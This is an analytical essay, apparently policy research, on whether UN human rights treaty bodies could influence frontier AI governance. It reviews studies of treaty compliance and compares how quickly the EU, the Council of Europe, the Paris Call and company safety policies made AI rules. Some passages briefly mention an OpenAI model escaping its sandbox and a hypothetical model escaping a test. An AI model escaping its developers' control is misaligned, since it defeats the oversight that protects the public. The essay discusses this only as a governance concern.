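| General Comment 25, as applied to AI | yes, on profiling, design and impact assessment | yes, in many countries | yes |
| Joint statement on AI and children's rights | partly | the same agencies | the same groups |
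| Working Group on buying and deploying AI (2025) | yes | public purchasers, some data regulators | scattered |
| OHCHR on due diligence (2026) | yes for government use, fewer for developers | some data regulators, few with expertise in frontier models | scattered |
| General Comment 36, on foreseeable threats to life | none on AI beyond weapons | the Human Rights Committee, through complaints | strong on climate, few on AI |
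| Türk's letter (September 2026) | three requests without thresholds | few | mostly outside the human rights field |

The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), led by the International Telecommunication Union and the Committee on the Rights of the Child, is the best placed of the newer texts because it builds on a working coalition. It notes that many provisions of General Comment 25 already apply to AI but calls for further guidance where needed. 5Rights Foundation (2026), an ally of the signatories, disagreed slightly about what is missing, arguing in July that the challenge "is no longer knowing what to do". 5Rights is probably right about a company that profiles children through a chatbot, but a regulator deciding which tests a new model must pass before release would find very little in either text.

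The coalition has already started on AI. In December 2024 a Council of Europe committee approved a proposal, written by 5Rights, for a tool to assess AI's impact on children's rights (*Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool*, Council of Europe, 2024). In the British Parliament, Baroness Kidron, the founder of 5Rights, has used General Comment 25 to argue for a code of practice on children and AI. The results are uneven. South Africa's 2024 AI policy framework did not address children, and a legal centre had to cite the general comment in its response.

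Frontier AI has no equivalent of 5Rights inside the UN human rights system. Some organisations know how to test advanced models, and some of these campaign for rules, but they mostly take their arguments to legislatures and the companies themselves. If a committee begins a general comment on AI, its choice of outside helpers will matter long after the drafting, because those helpers are the people most likely to be presenting the text to ministries five years later.

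## Studies of state practice: did governments change what they do?

Joining a human rights treaty seems to do little by itself to improve how a government treats people. Repeated reporting to a treaty body is associated with somewhat better practice. Governments comply with roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the treaty bodies' decisions on individual complaints. Citations of general comments are weaker evidence of change, because a ministry can copy General Comment 25 into a regulation, as Brazil's children's council more or less did, while companies go on profiling children.

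Most researchers have studied what happens when a state joins a treaty, reports under it or loses a case. The effect of a general comment is much harder to test, because every member state receives it on the same day, leaving no comparable members without it. Any effect on practice would have to come through the same reviews, courts and campaigns as the treaty's own effects.

### Why states that join differ from states that don't

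Comparing members of a treaty with non-members does not by itself show the treaty's effect, because the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with the treaty. Researchers call this selection.

Some governments join human rights treaties because they are already changing. *What a Difference do 20 Years Make?* (Viljoen and Murray, 2024) describes how Mexico's foreign policy on human rights shifted after one-party rule gave way to competitive politics. Mexico now belongs to all nine core UN human rights treaties. Turkey joined the two Covenants in 2003, while it was reforming its laws to enter the European Union. A researcher who saw either country ratify a treaty and then improve could easily credit the treaty with changes that an election or the EU had brought about.

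Other governments may join to look respectable. Egypt ratified six of the nine treaties under its authoritarian president, Hosni Mubarak. Membership can also make a country's record look worse if monitors then learn more about its abuses. These effects can bias a simple comparison in either direction.

### Hathaway's test of ratification

The best-known test is Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which used ratings of 166 countries over nearly 40 years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better ratings than those that had not, but many ratifying countries still broke the treaty.

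She then asked whether ratifying countries did better than otherwise expected. Her model allowed for democracy, wealth, economic growth, dependence on aid and war, among other factors. It also included each country's rating in the previous year, so that governments with very different records were not compared directly. In most versions she added a separate adjustment for each country, to capture lasting differences that the other factors missed. She measured treaty membership by years since ratification, because she expected any effect to build up slowly.

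| Treaty | What Hathaway measured | Link with ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | genocide | worse ratings, but only with the country adjustments |
| Convention against Torture | torture | worse ratings, but only without the country adjustments |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | fair trials, civil liberties | none she could detect |
| The Covenant's complaints procedure | fair trials, civil liberties | none she could detect |
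| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | men's share of seats in parliament | none overall, slight improvement in full democracies |
| Inter-American torture convention | torture | worse ratings with or without the country adjustments |
| European Convention on Human Rights | fair trials | worse ratings |

Hathaway found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better practice across all kinds of state. Ratification was associated with better practice in full democracies, but the only effect that is easy to express in ordinary units is small. In those countries, men's share of parliamentary seats was about 0.04 percentage points lower for each year since ratification, after controlling for other factors. After ten years, that is 0.4 points in a single year's figure, although some of the change carries over into later years.

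She explained the disappointing results by distinguishing what a treaty requires from what joining it signals. She argued that ratification takes little effort and wins a government some approval abroad, and that if nobody monitors compliance, it may even reduce the pressure for real reform. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) made a similar argument about "empty promises", but also held that the growing legitimacy of human rights gave campaigners the means to improve practice. Their *Justice Lost* (2007) examined the most repressive governments, and its subtitle refers to the law's failure "to matter where needed most".

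Hathaway did not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse, noting that abusive governments might be keener to ratify and that monitors might know more about countries that had ratified. Adjusting for country also makes one of the results for genocide and torture appear and the other disappear. Her finding of no clear improvement is much firmer than her evidence of harm.

### Do the scores mean the same thing every year?

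A more basic objection concerns the ratings themselves, many of which researchers build from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that these monitors have become stricter, because they look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse.

Recorded abuse can rise while actual abuse falls if monitors learn of a larger share of cases. If police in some country tortured 100 people in 1985 and monitors learned of 20 cases, and police tortured 50 people in 2005 and monitors learned of 40, the recorded number would have doubled while the real number halved. Guatemala is a milder, real example. State agents had been making opponents disappear there since the 1960s, but Amnesty International did not document disappearances until 1976. The State Department's section on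 torture in Guatemala was also far longer in 2001 than in 1981.

Courts have become stricter too. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999) the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment.

Fariss treated a government's respect for rights as something that cannot be observed directly and estimated it from many imperfect indicators. Earlier models assumed that a given score meant the same thing every year, but his let the meaning of the report-based scores change over time. As a fixed reference point, it used records of genocides and other mass killings, which researchers keep correcting as they learn more. His 9,267 yearly estimates, covering 1949 to 2010, showed respect for rights improving, whereas the older scores had stayed flat for 35 years. Ratifying the torture convention was now associated with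 better practice. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) extended this result to other human rights treaties.

The change of method matters for Hathaway's findings because her measure, years since ratification, rises over time, as does the monitors' strictness. She included a general time trend, but that would remove the problem only if monitors had become stricter at a steady pace and equally in all countries.

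Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replied that the improvement Fariss found came almost entirely from the data on mass killings. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, ran his model again and got an identical upward trend. When they gave every indicator a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

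Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, answered that his critics had mistaken the source of the drift. He argued that it arises when monitors write their reports, before academics score them. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, likewise argued that bias may enter while monitors compile the reports, but they thought it might also come from the people who score them.

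I think the random-number test badly weakens any claim that Fariss's scores show a decline in torture in particular. The older scores are still flawed, though, because monitors plainly look harder than they did in the 1970s. So whether ratification appears to help depends a good deal on what we assume the scores mean. Better scores wouldn't solve the selection problem either, since Mexico would still have joined the treaties while its politics were opening up.

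### Reporting to a committee

Governments ratify a treaty once but report to its committee every few years, so Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied reporting. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) examines the Convention against Torture, and they presented it as the first systematic study of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights. *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, the University of Pennsylvania's summary of another of their articles, describes evidence that reporting leads to better domestic policy on women's rights. The summary is enthusiastic, which is unsurprising because Simmons teaches there.

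Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, then asked how a report with no penalty attached could change anything. They documented four routes:

- Officials who prepare reports and defend them in Geneva come to accept the standards (the authors call this elite socialization).
- Governments learn what is going on in their own prisons or schools and become better at dealing with it.
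- Campaigners and journalists use the review to put pressure on the government at home.
- The exchange between states and committees develops the law itself.

All of this takes time, because campaigners need a second review to ask what happened after the first. By then, the official who defended the first report may have changed jobs. It helps that the quality of reports to the Committee against Torture rose over time, as Creamer and Simmons found in earlier work.

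When states negotiated the convention on racial discrimination in 1965, Sweden, the Netherlands and France were among those that thought reporting by states would be meaningless unless individuals could also complain. The newer research suggests they were too pessimistic.

However, governments also choose whether to report, which creates another selection problem. A government that sends a full report on time probably has a working human rights department and some interest in the subject, so it might have improved anyway. Comparing each country with its own past helps, but it can't separate the effect of reporting from the effect of a new minister who both sends the overdue report and reforms the prisons.

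The Universal Periodic Review offers a cleaner test. The UN scheduled the reviews by lottery, so a country's turn did not depend on its record. A difference between countries reviewed early and those reviewed late would be good evidence that review itself has an effect. But governments question each other in these reviews, so the result might not hold for a committee of experts.

### Twenty countries up close

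Statistical studies can find a pattern across 166 countries without showing how a treaty changed any particular law. Viljoen and Murray, working with Christof Heyns until his death in 2021, looked at individual countries instead. Teams based in 20 countries, four from each UN region, studied the treaties' influence on legislation, policy, court decisions and practice between July 1999 and June 2019. Seventeen of the 20 had also been in an earlier study, which covered the previous 30 years.

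The researchers read laws, judgments and parliamentary debates, and interviewed officials, activists and lawyers. Their instructions, *Background Information to Country Researchers* (Heyns, Viljoen and Murray, 2019), explain what counted as impact. The clearest case was an exact match, as when a committee asks a state to change its legal definition of torture and the legislature adopts the recommended wording. A minister's statement to parliament that a reform carried out a committee's recommendation also counted, as did a preamble that named the treaty.

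The weakest accepted evidence was that a government had adopted a measure after a committee recommended it. In one of the examples given to researchers, a committee recommends measures in December and the government adopts them four months later. Few governments draft and pass a law in four months, so the law was probably under way before the committee made its recommendations. But according to the instructions, a review can also influence a government before the committee has written anything, for instance while officials are preparing for it.

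Researchers had to say when something other than a treaty had driven a reform, and to record negative effects as well as positive ones. They also had to discuss a few specific recommendations in detail rather than attempt an overall picture. This makes the chapters more useful to read, but they show only that treaties sometimes change laws, not how often.

The legal changes are easiest to trace where a treaty requires something concrete. All 20 countries joined the 2006 disability convention, which requires governments to set up official contact points and independent bodies to monitor it. An optional protocol to the torture convention requires governments, within a year of ratifying, to set up a national body that visits prisons, but only 11 of the 20 had accepted it. Russia, for example, thought the protocol unnecessary because a European committee already inspected its prisons.

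Japan, Egypt, India and Jamaica had accepted none of the procedures that let people complain to UN committees. Japan argued that such complaints would undermine the independence of its judges, and Egypt said its own laws were sufficient. Poland feared that one of the procedures would bring challenges to its restrictive abortion law.

Countries became slower to report. Among the 17 that Viljoen and Murray could compare across the two periods, the number whose reports were more than three years late on average rose from four to eight. Only Australia, Colombia, the Czech Republic and Estonia became more punctual. This is discouraging if repeated reporting improves practice, and the postponed reviews of 2025 and 2026 added further delays.

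Viljoen and Murray warn against drawing general conclusions from 20 of the 193 UN members. They looked for links between a treaty and a domestic change, without claiming that the treaty had caused it. They recorded changes in laws, policies and institutions but did not try to measure whether people enjoyed their rights more.

Viljoen and Murray left out the United States, China and most of the other great powers because they thought that including every regional power might skew the results. That was reasonable for a study of the whole system, but it excluded the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

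### When a government loses a case

Views on individual complaints are a more direct test of a committee's influence. When a committee finds a violation, it says what the government should do, such as paying compensation, releasing a prisoner or changing a law. A researcher can then check whether the government did it.

For a long time, no single source recorded both the committees' decisions and what states did in response. Ullmann and von Staden (2024), in *A Room Full of 'Views'*, matched every decision the committees published between 1979 and 2019 with information on the state's response. Schoner, in *Quasi-Judicial Decisions*, introduced another dataset of decisions on individual petitions and complained that poor data had held research back.

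Governments complied with between 19% and 39% of Views, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*. The range is wide partly because researchers can count compliance as all-or-nothing or by degree. If a committee asks a government to pay a victim, reopen his trial and amend a law, and the government only pays, an all-or-nothing count scores that as a failure, while a graded count might count it as one-third compliance.

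The rate also depends on the available evidence. The committees rely mostly on governments and complainants to tell them what happened, and they consider only a few cases at each follow-up session. Viljoen and Murray note that the number of open cases keeps growing as a result. Some governments may have done what the committee asked without telling it, and others may have promised a law that never passed.

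OpenGlobalRights compared the committees' compliance rate with those of the regional courts, whose judgments are binding. Researchers have found compliance of 50–60% for the European Court of Human Rights and 14% for the Inter-American Court. The committees' rate falls between the two, which suggests that legal force matters less than one might think. The comparison is rough because the Inter-American Court often orders a long list of remedies, which makes full compliance harder, while the European Court deals with richer countries and has a committee of governments that supervises its judgments.

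OpenGlobalRights also reported that governments often fail to comply because of managerial obstacles. This is a more hopeful explanation than defiance, since a government can give a ministry a budget and a deadline. It would also help explain why some governments that lose cases do nothing even when the remedy is cheap.

In the 20 countries that Viljoen and Murray studied, the Human Rights Committee found violations in 108 cases up to June 1999 and 205 in the following 20 years. (They give a total of 285 for the later period, but their country figures add up to 205, and the difference of 80 equals the figure for the Western group.) Excluding Jamaica, which accounts for 77 of the earlier cases, the number rose from 31 to 198. The increase probably has more to do with more people complaining than with governments behaving worse.

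These rates cover only states that agreed to let committees hear complaints against them, and those states are presumably more willing than others to accept the outcome. Governments that have refused would probably comply less often with rulings against them.

### How much of this carries over to AI

None of these studies measured how governments deal with private technology companies. The ratings cover killings, torture, trials and civil liberties, which depend mostly on how police, prisons and courts behave. A government can stop torture by giving orders to its own staff. To control a frontier model, it needs a regulator with technical skill, and the companies can lobby, sue or move their work elsewhere. This difference limits how far the findings apply to AI more than anything else does, and it would do so even if the United States had ratified every treaty.

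The evidence applies better to police face recognition and automated welfare decisions, because officials choose those systems and can switch them off. Repeated reviews and lawsuits could plausibly change these practices over several years.

Some of the missing American ratifications matter more than others. Of the nine core treaties, the United States has joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the conventions on torture and racial discrimination. It has signed but not ratified the economic and social Covenant and the conventions on women, children and disability. It is the only UN member outside the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so General Comment 25, which has the best record of uptake of any text on digital matters, doesn't bind it even indirectly. The Committee on the Rights of the Child can review the United States only under two narrower protocols, on child soldiers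 and on the sale and sexual exploitation of children.

Privacy, free expression and loss of control of AI are less affected, because they fall under a Covenant that the United States has joined, and the racial discrimination convention covers some biased algorithms. China has joined six of the nine treaties, including the convention on children. Hathaway's results give good reason not to judge commitment by ratifications alone, which would make China look more committed than the United States.

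The lack of a route through the American courts is probably worse than the missing treaties. When the United States ratified the civil and political Covenant in 1992, it declared that the main articles were not "self-executing", meaning that people can't rely on them in court unless Congress passes a law to give them effect. It has also refused to let any UN committee hear individual complaints. Viljoen and Murray cite an article by Kenneth Roth that called American ratification a "charade". An American judge could not use the Covenant to strike down an AI law the way a Dutch court used a European treaty to strike down SyRI.

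Other routes remain open in the United States. It has a free press and many campaign groups, and Hathaway's better results came from full democracies. Campaigners can raise AI with the Human Rights Committee and use its findings in Congress or state legislatures. Viljoen and Murray describe applying treaty standards below the national level as an emerging challenge. Doing so may be useful for AI, since fifteen state attorneys general took up the Hugging Face incident. They don't normally deal with the UN bodies in Geneva, so a committee that wanted to influence American AI policy would have to find people who could reach them.

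The domestic routes are much narrower in China, where courts are not independent of the Communist Party and campaigners work under heavy restrictions. The research gives little reason to expect a UN recommendation to change Chinese policy unless the government already wants the change. The government may want to regulate frontier AI for its own reasons, in which case a later study could wrongly credit the treaty.

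**Most frontier AI development happens in a few countries.** An average across 166 countries is a poor guide to what two unusual governments will do, particularly when both are powerful enough to ignore criticism. But a UN body would have to persuade only the few governments where most of the development happens. Governments elsewhere can also set conditions for selling AI to their citizens, as Brazil and the EU have done for children, though those rules don't apply to experiments inside a company.

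One weakness that Hathaway saw in human rights treaties also does not apply to frontier AI. She argued that governments rarely punish each other for abuses because a state that mistreats its own citizens does no direct harm to its neighbours. An AI system that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could do great harm abroad, so other governments would have a selfish reason to insist on safeguards. But they might well prefer to do so through trade talks or the Security Council rather than the treaty bodies.

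**The slow effect of treaties weakens the case for using them to regulate particular AI models.** Hathaway expected treaty effects to build up over years, and the routes to influence that Creamer and Simmons describe depend on repetition. Several generations of models could come and go between two reviews. The delay matters much less for building an institution, such as an AI regulator with a right to inspect, because it would still be useful after the models had changed. The national bodies that visit prisons are a fair precedent, but a treaty protocol created them, and a general comment could only recommend similar bodies for AI.

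Governments hide torture too, and monitors have gradually got better at finding it by building networks of local groups and gaining access to prisons, witnesses and documents. Monitoring of AI companies could improve in a similar way, through employees who speak out and researchers with access to models, but the committees would need a source of information they don't have now. Hathaway contrasted human rights treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions. Simmons had found that the rule influenced governments, and information on compliance with it is readily available.

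The mandatory incident reports that Türk proposed would supply some of this information, if governments passed it on. Creamer and Simmons note, from research on corporate self-reporting, that companies have a reason to report a problem if they expect lighter treatment than if someone else discovered it. The US energy market regulator works roughly this way and has closed many self-reported cases without sanctions. A UN committee can't offer companies lenience or threaten them with penalties, so a national regulator would have to do so.

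Fariss's argument would apply to such reports from their first year. A country that began requiring them would record more AI incidents than a country that didn't, and probably more each year as companies learned what to report and regulators learned where to look. A committee comparing the two could easily praise the wrong government. It would do better to ask each state for its reporting rule along with the count, and to track when the definition of an incident changed.

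## Comparison: how fast other bodies have made rules for AI

The treaty bodies write about as fast as other bodies that need many parties to agree. The Council of Europe drafted its AI convention in about 23 months, which is also the median for the seven general comments examined earlier, and the EU took 38 months for its AI Act. The treaty bodies are slower mainly to start and revise their texts. By 2021 the EU and UNESCO were working on AI texts, whereas no treaty body appears to have begun a general comment devoted to AI yet.

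The table counts from the formal instruction or proposal where there was one, and leaves out earlier preparation.

| Text or body | Work began | Finished | Months | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General comments (median of seven) | varies | varies | 23 | in use from adoption |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 2020 | November 2021 | under 24 | in use from adoption |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 | partly in application |
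| Council of Europe AI convention | June 2022 | May 2024 | 23 | not in force |
| First International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | January 2025 | 15 | second edition out |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024 | August 2025 (creation) | 11 | both met in July 2026 |
| EU amendment to the AI Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | in force |
| Paris Call | not public | November 2026 | probably under 2 for the final wording | signed, voluntary |
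| Anthropic's safety policy | first version September 2023 | revised four times by February 2026 | 1.5 to 13 between versions | in use |

UNESCO's recommendation is the closest equivalent to a general comment, because it isn't binding and applies worldwide. A treaty body of 18 people takes about as long to write a general comment as UNESCO took to write its recommendation. According to CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a compilation by an advocacy group, UNESCO will support 193 member states in carrying out the recommendation.

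### A treaty that binds nobody yet

In 2019 the Council of Europe asked a committee whether a binding treaty on AI was feasible. On 30 June 2022 its governments told a successor committee to write one, according to Digital Policy Alert. The committee published a draft in July 2023 and finished the text in March 2024, and ministers adopted it that May.

All 46 member states negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Council says 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. With that many people involved, 23 months was fairly quick.

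Ratification has been much slower. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. If the other four required ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

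A general comment skips this stage, since a committee can apply it to the next state it reviews. But a government can object that it never agreed to the interpretation, as Iran did over General Comment 25, while a state that ratifies the convention can't make that objection.

However, the convention gives governments a lot of discretion in how they apply it to private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the main chapters to them, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would meet its obligation to cover private companies through its AI Act, so the treaty's effect on companies in Europe depends largely on whether the Act works.

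### The EU's postponed deadlines

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and they added a chapter on such models. If the EU had moved faster, it would probably have passed the law without that chapter and then had to amend it. This is a reasonable argument against judging rule-makers by speed alone.

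The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, and impose fines. No other rule-maker in the table has the legal power to test a frontier model if its developer objects.

Most obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as toys, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

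The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attribute it to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up their authorities. The principles had been settled since 2024, but companies still lacked the detail they needed to comply with them. A general comment on AI would also leave that detail to others, and a treaty body has no standards organisation to supply it.

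The EU adopted the postponement quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Governments and the Parliament reached a deal in May 2026, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. That deadline probably pushed negotiators to agree, and it is easier to find a majority for giving companies more time than for imposing new duties.

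But the same regulation also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps since they had adopted the Act. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for this purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. Providers may still develop the underlying capability.

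A regulator can test whether an output is reproducible and whether a safeguard stops it. None of the red lines that UN human rights bodies have proposed for AI includes such a test. The EU added its test two years after adopting the Act, about as long as a committee takes to write a general comment, but the EU already had a law to amend.

### Quick agreements in Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Call refers to a Security Council meeting on 23 September, so the organisers must have settled the final wording within seven weeks of that meeting.

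The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

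The developers promised to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This is more than the EU's high-risk rules require, and it covers the stage at which OpenAI's model escaped from its sandbox in July. They also promised to disclose capabilities and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, as they will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence later repeats "as appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The signatories set no common limit on risk.

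Türk had published his open letter eight weeks earlier. The Paris signatories agreed to voluntary versions of two of his three requests, on incident reports and verification, and left out the third, on human rights due diligence. Their declaration does not contain the words "human rights". They named the Security Council meeting and several summits as groundwork, but not the letter.

Countries and companies that agree with each other can evidently finish a text in weeks. Those that disagree can stay away, as the United States and China did, but a Human Rights Committee member who dislikes a draft still takes part in discussing it.

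### The UN's own AI bodies

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report. According to the paper, the panel presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed a panel of this kind, so they have some reason to admire it. Even so, the panel's forty members, appointed in February,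 finished the report in about five months, less time than any of the seven general comments took.

The panel reviews existing research. It doesn't negotiate rules and has no right to examine a model. The Dialogue is a place for governments to talk, and it can't bind anyone.

In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) had asked the Dialogue to define its relationship to existing UN processes. It had also asked what leverage governments would have if major AI companies declined to take part. The unclear relationship to other UN processes was visible in July, when the Dialogue's second day fell on the last day of the Human Rights Council's session, also in Geneva. OHCHR had presented its report on AI and due diligence at that session. Small delegations probably had to choose between the two meetings.

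Another scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, has been faster. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Short updates came out in October and November 2025 because the science was changing too quickly for an annual report to keep up.

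The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the writers he leads decide what goes into the International AI Safety Report. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts but can't veto any of the text. The writers also avoid recommending policies, which leaves governments less to object to. A treaty body could publish an interim text in the same way, but it couldn't leave out the recommendations, because the purpose of a general comment is to tell states what to do.

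### Companies revise within months

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. By February 2026 it had revised the policy four times, at intervals ranging from six weeks to 13 months. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025.

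The companies that write these policies can test the models directly. When a test is too easy or a threshold too vague, they can change it without asking any government. A UN committee in Geneva learns about the problem later, if the company publishes it.

The companies can loosen their policies just as quickly. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped an earlier commitment to hold back training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards were inadequate. Nobody outside the companies had to agree to either change. Rules that depend on competitors' behaviour protect the public weakly, and a treaty body would find it very hard to withdraw a right in the same way.

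The next table sets out who has to agree to each text and whether the authors can test a model.

| Text or body | Who has to agree | Does it bind? | Can the authors test models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General comment | a majority of the committee, in practice nearly all members | no | no |
| Council of Europe convention | negotiating states, then each state that ratifies | yes, once in force, on states | no |
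| EU AI Act | the European Parliament and a qualified majority of EU governments | yes, including on companies | yes, through the AI Office |
| UN scientific panel | its 40 members | no | no |
| Global Dialogue | governments | no | no |
| International AI Safety Report | the chair and writers | no | not as authors, though some work for organisations that do |
| Paris Call | each signatory | no | companies can, and Britain has a testing institute that developers work with |
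| Company safety policy | the company's leadership | only as far as the company chooses | yes |

Only the EU combines binding rules with access to models, and it took the longest to write its text. The quick texts either came from people who didn't have to reach agreement with opponents or were not binding. A general comment takes as long as a treaty and is no more binding than the Paris Call, although a court is far more likely to take it seriously.

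### A rapporteur for new technologies

In February 2024 the President of the Human Rights Council appointed co-facilitators to lead discussions on AI and other new technologies. The Council's *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024), prepared for a meeting that July, contains their draft recommendations, including one to "explore the opportunity" of appointing a special procedures expert on these subjects.

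The Council does not seem to have acted on this. At its June–July 2026 session it filled four vacant mandates, on hazardous waste, freedom of expression, health and torture, according to the Universal Rights Group. None of them is a technology mandate, although the expert on expression will have to deal with AI.

The privacy mandate is the best precedent. In June 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. The Council created a special rapporteur on privacy 21 months later, in March 2015, and the first report came out 12 months after that, in March 2016.

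If the Council created a technology mandate in March 2027, the rapporteur's first report would appear around March 2028. If the Human Rights Committee began a general comment at the same time and worked as fast as it did on General Comment 38, it could finish a few months after that report. The rapporteur's advantage would come later, from publishing a new report every year and writing letters to governments and companies in between.

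The Council can adopt a resolution quickly. Of the 28 texts it adopted in that session, 25 passed by consensus. Governments proposed 20 written amendments, but the Council rejected nine and the sponsors withdrew the other eleven. Funding would be a bigger obstacle, because the budget cuts already affect existing mandates. A new mandate could easily leave the experts on privacy and expression with less help, and perhaps give them an excuse to leave AI to someone else.

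The co-facilitators also listed cheaper options. Existing mandate holders could cover AI in their reports, and states could describe what they do about AI in the Universal Periodic Review. The second option would mean regular questions to China about AI, which the Human Rights Committee can't ask. It would have less effect on the United States, which did not attend its review in November.

### Statements before general comments

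A committee can publish a short statement without the two readings and public consultation that a general comment needs. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the Human Rights Committee issued a statement on 24 April, 44 days later. The Committee reminded governments that were suspending rights under emergency powers to notify other states and to go no further than the emergency strictly required.

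The Committee could work that fast because it had already interpreted the law on emergencies in a 2001 general comment and only had to apply it. A statement on AI would also depend on older texts. If another model escaped from a test, the Committee could rely on the duty in General Comment 36 to address foreseeable threats to life. For a statement on chatbots and personal data, it would have to start from the 1988 general comment on privacy, which offers much less.

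Committees can also issue joint statements, as five did on climate change in September 2019, a week before a UN climate summit. One of the five, the Committee on the Rights of the Child, followed with a full general comment on the environment and climate change in 2023. The joint statement gave governments a position four years earlier, but the Committee still had to write the longer text.

A committee can produce a statement with a few hours of meeting time and some work by email. But the statement's authority is limited, because nobody outside the committee has had a chance to object and there is little room to explain the reasoning. Lord Hoffmann dismissed the Committee against Torture's remark on compensation partly because the Committee gave no reasons, and a judge could make the same criticism of a two-page statement on AI.

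A committee can recover some of that authority by building on the statement later. General Comment 38 quoted the 2019 joint statement on freedom of association six years after it appeared. This suggests publishing a statement while the subject is new and starting work on the general comment at the same time.

### The early warning procedure

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination has had an early warning and urgent action procedure since 1993. It lets the Committee take up a serious situation without waiting for a state's report or a complaint, and publish a decision addressed to the government.

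On 11 and 12 August 2017 white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, and one of them drove a car into a crowd, killing a woman. The Committee adopted a decision on the United States on 18 August, helped by already being in session. In November 2022 it used the same procedure for China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, 12 weeks after OHCHR published an assessment of abuses there.

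The United States and China have both joined the racial discrimination convention. The Committee against Torture and the Committee on the Rights of the Child can also review both countries, though the latter can review the United States only under two narrow protocols. If police in either country used a face-recognition system that repeatedly misidentified members of one ethnic group, the racial discrimination committee could respond within weeks. It could not respond this way to a model that had escaped its developer's control, because racial discrimination would not be the issue.

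There is little sign that either government changed its policy because of these decisions. The Committee also has to rely mainly on information from campaigners and other UN bodies, often before the government has given a full answer, so a mistake would be more likely than in an ordinary review. And an urgent procedure has less effect if the Committee uses it for every worrying product.

The Committee's speed also depends on when it meets. If the Charlottesville march had taken place in August 2025, when the UN cancelled the Committee's session, members would have had to respond online. This is possible, since they adopted a draft online the following month, but it means more unpaid work.

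### Revising on a schedule

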